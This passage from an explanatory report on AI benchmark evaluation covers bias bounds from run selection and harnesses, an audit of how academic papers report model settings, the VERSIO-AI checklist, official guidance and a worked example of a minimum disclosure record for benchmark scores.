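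A buyer choosing between finished products would count B's harness advantage and correct only for the 3 points from run selection. A's 60% would then be the doubtful figure, since A might do much better in a harness made for it.

Bounds can also be used to combine several results for the same system. Suppose a customer has run B in the common harness on 50 tasks from the same pool, and it solved 29, or 58%. Pooling this with the developer's 140 successes in 200 gives 67.6%, but that figure mostly reflects the developer's result, which is larger and more biased. The customer's test alone gives a range of 44% to 72%. B's true score should lie where this range overlaps the one from the developer's result, between 46% and 72%. The overlap is slightly less certain to contain the true score than either range alone, because each range has up to a 5% chance of missing it.

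### Are wide bounds useful?

Some analysts would find a range of 46% to 76% useless. Someone who has to choose a system today can't wait for a perfect test, and bounds this wide would leave most pairs of leading systems unranked. The bounds also don't show that a bias of 18 points is less likely than one of 9, even though the two biases are unlikely to reach their maximums together. These analysts would argue for subtracting the best estimate of the bias and accepting some risk of error.

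Suppose the estimate of bias comes from five other developers, whose reported scores were 2, 5, 9, 13 and 16 points higher than the scores their systems got in the common harness. The average is 9, so the analyst subtracts 9 points from B's 70% and gets 61%. With sampling error alone, the range is 55% to 67%, which looks almost as reliable as the result for A. But that range is too narrow because it assumes that B's developer has exactly the average bias, when the five examples differ by up to 14 points. Allowing for those differences widens the range to about 47% to 75%, and allowing for having only five examples would widen it further. The corrected score therefore has almost as much uncertainty as the worst-case bounds.

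The hierarchical approach is still useful here. With the wider uncertainty, it gives about a 55% chance that B is better in the common harness, so a buyer who has to decide today can treat the systems as roughly equal and choose on price or reliability. That is a better use of the estimate than reporting that B leads by 1 point.

Bounds also depend on judgement, because someone has to choose the limit of 15 points. If that limit also came from other systems' harness gaps, it could be too low for B. An analyst can make the choice less important by calculating how much bias would erase the reported lead. B's reported lead over A is 10 points, so it disappears if run selection and the harness together added at least 10. Readers who disagree about the likely size of the bias can then see whether their disagreement changes the conclusion.

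Wide bounds can still settle some comparisons. With the same limits on bias, B would be clearly ahead of A if B's developer had reported more than about 86%, and clearly behind if it had reported less than about 50%. Between those figures, the bounds can't rank the systems because the possible bias is large enough to change the answer.

Evaluators may also be able to make a decision without ranking the systems. METR could not say whether Sol's time horizon was nearer 11 hours or 270, but it had other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. From these it judged that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, and that it would not enable fully automated AI research. This conclusion is less certain than one based on a good measurement, and part of the evidence came from the developer. But it answered the question that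 mattered for the risk assessment without METR having to choose one of the three time horizons.

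## Reporting results so that others can compare them

Much of the uncertainty about system B in the last example arose because its developer didn't say whether the 70% was a typical run or the best of several. The developer knew this and could have reported it in one sentence. Readers often face this problem because researchers and companies seldom report everything that a comparison needs.

### What published evaluations leave out

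In *Frontier Lag*, an audit revised in September, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) measured how often academic papers omit such details. They searched a large index of research published between January 2022 and April 2026, then used a language model to select 18,574 papers that had tested a named model on a practical task, in fields such as medicine, law and coding. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare the best model tested in each paper with the best model available to the public at the time of the test. The median paper's model was 10.45 points behind, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap grew by about 4 points a year.

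The full text could be retrieved for about a quarter of the papers. For each detail, the table shows how many of these papers stated it, counting only those to which it applied.

| Detail | Share of full texts that state it |
|---|---|
| How the researchers prompted the model | 71.9% |
| Whether reasoning was on, for models that can reason | 21.2% |
| When the tests took place | 18.4% |
| Whether the model had tools, for models that can use them | 5.6% |
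| Every setting that applied | 1.2% |

In an estimated 52.5% of abstracts, the conclusion was also about "AI" in general instead of the model tested. A reader could conclude from such an abstract that AI fails at medical diagnosis, when the researchers had tested only a small, cheap model without tools.

The median gap drops to 3.52 points among the 746 papers that state a test date and whose models have an index score. For papers without a date, Gringras and Salahshoor generally assumed testing took place 180 days before publication. Assuming an earlier date makes the gap smaller, because the best available model was weaker then. The overall median is 14.84 points with an assumed delay of zero and 3.83 points with a delay of one year.

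One explanation for the drop is that the assumed test dates are too late. The 180 days is roughly the typical time between submission and publication, but researchers have to run their tests before they submit. The best available model gained about 12.5 points a year, so a drop of 7 points equals about 200 days of progress. If most tests took place a little over a year before publication, the dates alone could explain the drop.

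The other explanation is that papers with dates differ from the rest. Researchers who record the date may also take more care to test a recent model. The papers with retrievable full text also include more from 2023 and 2024, when the gap was smaller. One check would be to apply the 180-day assumption to the 746 papers whose real dates are known. If their median rose to about 10 points, the assumption would explain the difference. Until this is checked, it is safe to say that most papers test models behind the best available, but the typical gap could be from about 4 to 15 points.

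The audit does not show that any paper reached the wrong conclusion, because nobody repeated the tests with newer models. Testing an older model can also be the right choice, for example if a hospital already uses it. The audit also does not establish why researchers chose the models they did, though publication delays and the price of the best models are plausible reasons.

### The VERSIO-AI checklist

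Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist, VERSIO-AI, for papers that test an existing model on a practical task. Version 1.2 is a candidate standard, open for public comment.

| Part | Items |
|---|---|
| Identifying the model | 1. Exact version; 2. Provider and means of access; 3. Dates of access or testing |
| Tier and comparison | 4. Which tier of the model family, and why; 5. Whether the claim is about the frontier, models in use or one tier; 6. What the researchers compared the model with |
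| Configuration | 7. Whether reasoning was on; 8. Reasoning effort or budget; 9. Tools and retrieval; 10. Harness and number of turns; 11. Prompting strategy |
| Evaluation and interpretation | 12. Sampling settings and runs per item; 13. Whether the conclusion fits the evidence |

They suggest that journals reject a paper without review if it fails item 1, 5 or 7. Meeting all three would take about 500 characters. However, the checklist's separate specification uses items 1 and 3 instead, and nobody has yet reconciled the two rules. The audit's results are a good reason to include item 3, since changing the assumed test dates moved the main result by 11 points.

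The checklist would make it much easier to tell which system a paper tested, but it does less about selection and effort. None of the 13 titles mentions how many versions or settings the researchers tried, how they picked the published figure, or how long they spent tuning. The titles also don't mention the scoring rule or task-by-task results. A company could complete every item and still report only the best of ten versions. This matters less for the academic papers the checklist is meant for, because their researchers usually test other people's finished models.

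### What official guidance asks for

NIST released an initial public draft of AI 800-2, its guidance on automated benchmark tests, in January 2026. It took comments until 31 March, and international guidance published in July still linked to the draft. The voluntary practices cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. They also cover elicitation, which the draft calls "performance optimization". The draft is limited to automated benchmarks, so it does not cover a single impressive example published by a company.

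AI 800-3, a report on statistical methods that NIST published in February, recommends that evaluators state whether they are estimating accuracy on the benchmark's own questions or on similar ones, and that they disclose the assumptions behind their analysis. It also demonstrates a mixed model, a type of regression that estimates each system's ability and each question's difficulty together. Using results from 22 language models on three benchmarks, NIST separated differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. The language models averaged about 83% on both a set of questions about tables and a set about formal logic, but they answered individual questions about tables more consistently. This kind of analysis helps with noise, but not with selected evidence or differences in effort.

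*Best Practice* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) gives the most detailed advice on effort. It recommends that evaluators record which settings they tried, which they discarded and why they chose the final one. It also recommends labelling each log as a debugging, development or final run, which would let an auditor count the runs behind a score.

As a starting point, the guide suggests using two to five benchmark items for first experiments, 70 to 80% of the items for tuning, and 20 to 30% for the final test. On a benchmark of 500 tasks, that would leave only 100 to 150 for the final score. For a system that scores 79%, the standard error would be 3.3 to 4.1 points, compared with 1.8 on all 500. An evaluator with a large benchmark can tune on a smaller share. Whatever the split, readers need to know which tasks produced the published score.

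The guide does not include the total time spent on tuning among the things to report. It is also written for outside evaluators, who may not know how many versions a developer tested privately.

According to a footnote in the guide, Appendix 3 of the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. External validity means that results carry over to real conditions, so a score from a badly fitted harness could fail that criterion. But even when evaluations meet all three criteria, readers may still not know how much tuning each model received, because two companies could both produce reproducible results after very different amounts of work.

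Canada's innovation department (ISED) gives a shorter list in *What information should AI evaluators share?* It says evaluators should at least state the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the limits of the result, and any conflicts of interest. Stating conflicts of interest is useful because developers have more reason than outsiders to choose a flattering result. This list also has no separate entry for selection or tuning effort.

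### A minimum record

Suppose a company announces that its model scores 84% on a benchmark of 500 programming tasks. The table lists 12 entries the company should publish with the score, along with each entry's purpose and its value in this invented case.

| Entry | The company's answer | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model and date | Release 3.1, high reasoning effort, 2 to 6 November 2026 | Compare it with rivals of the same period, and notice if the model has changed since |
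| Task set | 400 listed tasks; the other 100 were for development | Check for tuning on the test, and compare systems on shared tasks |
| Harness version | The company's own, with the exact code version | Run a rival in it, or avoid treating its effect as the model's |
| Budget | 8 million tokens per attempt; 6% of attempts reached the limit | Match the budget with a rival's, and see how many runs were cut short |
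| Attempts | One per task in each of five runs, without feedback | Convert the result to pass@k or pass^k, up to five attempts |
| Selection rule | The best of the five runs | Replace the best run with the average |
| Versions tried | Six; the company chose one using the development tasks | Decide whether to correct for the winner's curse |
| Effort spent | 30 engineer-days and 45 configurations | Judge whether a rival had a fair chance |
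| Human help | None after each attempt began | Separate the system's ability from that of its helpers |
| Scoring rule | Every hidden test must pass; cheating counts as failure | Score a rival by the same rule |
| Exclusions | 20 tasks on which the test machine ran out of memory in every run | Put the tasks back and calculate upper and lower limits |
| Per-task results | A file with the outcomes of all 2,000 attempts | Use the paired method, and check the company's arithmetic |

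Readers can use some of these entries to correct the comparison, but others only show that a correction is needed. For example, a reader who knows that the company spent 30 engineer-days on tuning still can't tell how much a rival would gain from the same work.

With this record, a reader can work out where the 84% came from. The company excluded 20 tasks, leaving 380. Its five runs solved 319, 314, 311, 310 and 306 of them. The 84% is the best run's score (319/380). The average was 312, or 82.1%.

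The company also has to account for the 20 excluded tasks. Its score is 312/400, or 78.0%, if they count as failures and 83.0% if they count as successes. The lower figure is the better headline, because a customer with the same setup would have received no answer on those tasks. But those failures may have had little to do with the model, so the company should also publish the 82.1%, which leaves those tasks out.

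No correction is needed for the six versions, because the company chose between them on separate tasks. If it had used the 400 test tasks, luck could have added up to about 2 points, assuming that the versions were equally good and their errors independent. The comparable version of the claim would read:

> Release 3.1 solved 78.0% of 400 programming tasks with one attempt at each, averaged over five runs in early November 2026 (95% interval 74.5% to 81.5%). This counts as failures 20 tasks on which the test machine ran out of memory. Without them, the average is 82.1%. The model used high reasoning effort and up to 8 million tokens per attempt, with no human help. The company spent 30 engineer-days tuning its harness on 100 other tasks, and used the same tasks to choose this release from six versions. A solution had to pass every hidden test, and cheating counted as failure. The full record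 lists the tasks, code version and result of every attempt.

If the company has the data, it should add a curve showing the score at smaller budgets, since one budget may favour its model.

Now suppose an institute reports that a rival model averages 75.0% over five runs on the same 400 tasks, with the same budget and scoring rule. The institute used a public harness and spent two engineer-days on tuning. The original headline suggested that the company's model led by 9 points, but it leads by 3 on the comparable figures. The per-task results may show whether that lead is more than noise. Someone would have to run both models in the same harness with similar effort to tell whether the lead comes from the model or from the extra 28 days of work on its harness.

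### Cost, secrecy and leaked tests

Much of this information takes little work to report, even for small teams that can't always afford five runs or several budgets. A company that chose the best of five runs already knows that it did so and can say so in a sentence. The same is true of exclusions and human help. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science leaves open which practices small teams should put first. A team with little money should therefore begin with these entries and run the benchmark once if it can't afford more. One ordinary run with its selection rule stated is easier to use than the best of an unknown number. Per-task results also take little extra work to report, since the evaluator needs them to calculate the average.

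Tuning effort is harder to record after the work is over, because engineers may not remember how they divided their time. A rough log kept during the project is usually enough, since readers need to distinguish two days of tuning from thirty, but seldom 28 from 32.

Commercial secrecy is a stronger objection. Prompts and harness code can be valuable, and a list of discarded versions might reveal a company's plans. But many of the most useful entries are only counts, and competitors learn little from knowing that a company tried six versions if it doesn't describe them. For the other entries, ISED suggests different levels of disclosure for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and for developers. A company could publish the scores and counts and let an auditor inspect the code. The public would then have to trust the auditor, so the company should also disclose its relationship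 with the auditor.

The third objection is that detailed reports can spoil the test. If the questions become public, later models may train on them, which will raise their scores without a matching gain in ability. Some questions, such as those on making weapons, are also dangerous to publish. But evaluators can allow paired comparisons without releasing the questions, by numbering the tasks and publishing only the outcome of each. ISED also proposes that independent bodies keep part of each benchmark private. If a model does much better on the public part than on a private part of equal difficulty, it may have trained on the public questions. The private part has to be large, because developers can use published questions to generate similar training material.

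Releasing only the outcome on each private task can still leak information over time. A developer that sees these outcomes after each submission can keep whichever changes raise its score, without ever reading the questions. The body that holds the private tasks can limit the number of submissions or release the per-task outcomes only when it retires the benchmark.

### Pre-registration, independent reruns and sealed logs

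Honest reporting is hard to enforce because readers can't see what an evaluator left out. Leech, Vazquez and colleagues (2024) describe 44 questionable practices in evaluating machine-learning models that fall short of fraud. Pre-registration prevents some of them by fixing the plan before there are results to choose from. In the worked example, the company could have registered a plan to publish the average of five runs and count crashes as failures. It would then have had to report 78.0% or explain why it had changed the plan.

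A registered plan only helps if people can find it and compare it with the report. Otherwise, a company could register ten plans privately and reveal only the one that turned out best. Registration also doesn't make effort equal, since a company can openly plan to tune one model for 30 days and another for two days.

The *Frontier Lag* audit shows that registering a plan gives readers a rule for judging mistakes, even though it doesn't prevent them. Gringras and Salahshoor had committed to stopping if two readers' agreement on the main model in each paper fell below 0.80, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The two readers reached only 0.681. The audit continued because Gringras and Salahshoor had instead checked agreement on an easier question, whether a paper named any model at all, which gave 0.896. They later disclosed the error and ran further checks, which left the main finding in place.

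An independent evaluator who runs the released model once, on new tasks, removes the effects of lucky runs and of tuning on the test. NIST has begun a programme of this kind. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, the programme keeps the test data hidden from the models before testing and will first focus on large models that handle both images and text.

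An outside evaluator may understate what a model can do by using a poor harness or a faulty copy of the model. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends doing a small trial run to check that results roughly match published ones, and investigating if they differ substantially. Evaluators should investigate surprisingly high scores as carefully as low ones. If they look for faults only when a model does worse than its developer claimed, their corrections will tend to push the score towards the developer's figure.

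Sealed logs can help when a company won't publish its records. The company saves every run in a file and publishes the file's hash, a short code calculated from its contents. Changing even one result would change the hash, so an auditor can later confirm that the file is the original. The auditor can then count the runs, versions and exclusions in it.

The hash can't prove that the log was complete when the company sealed it, since the company might not have recorded every run. The auditor can look for missing runs by comparing the log with computing bills or the model's usage records. This works best when another company hosts the model. A company that runs the tests on its own servers also controls most of these records, so the auditor needs access to the servers during the tests.
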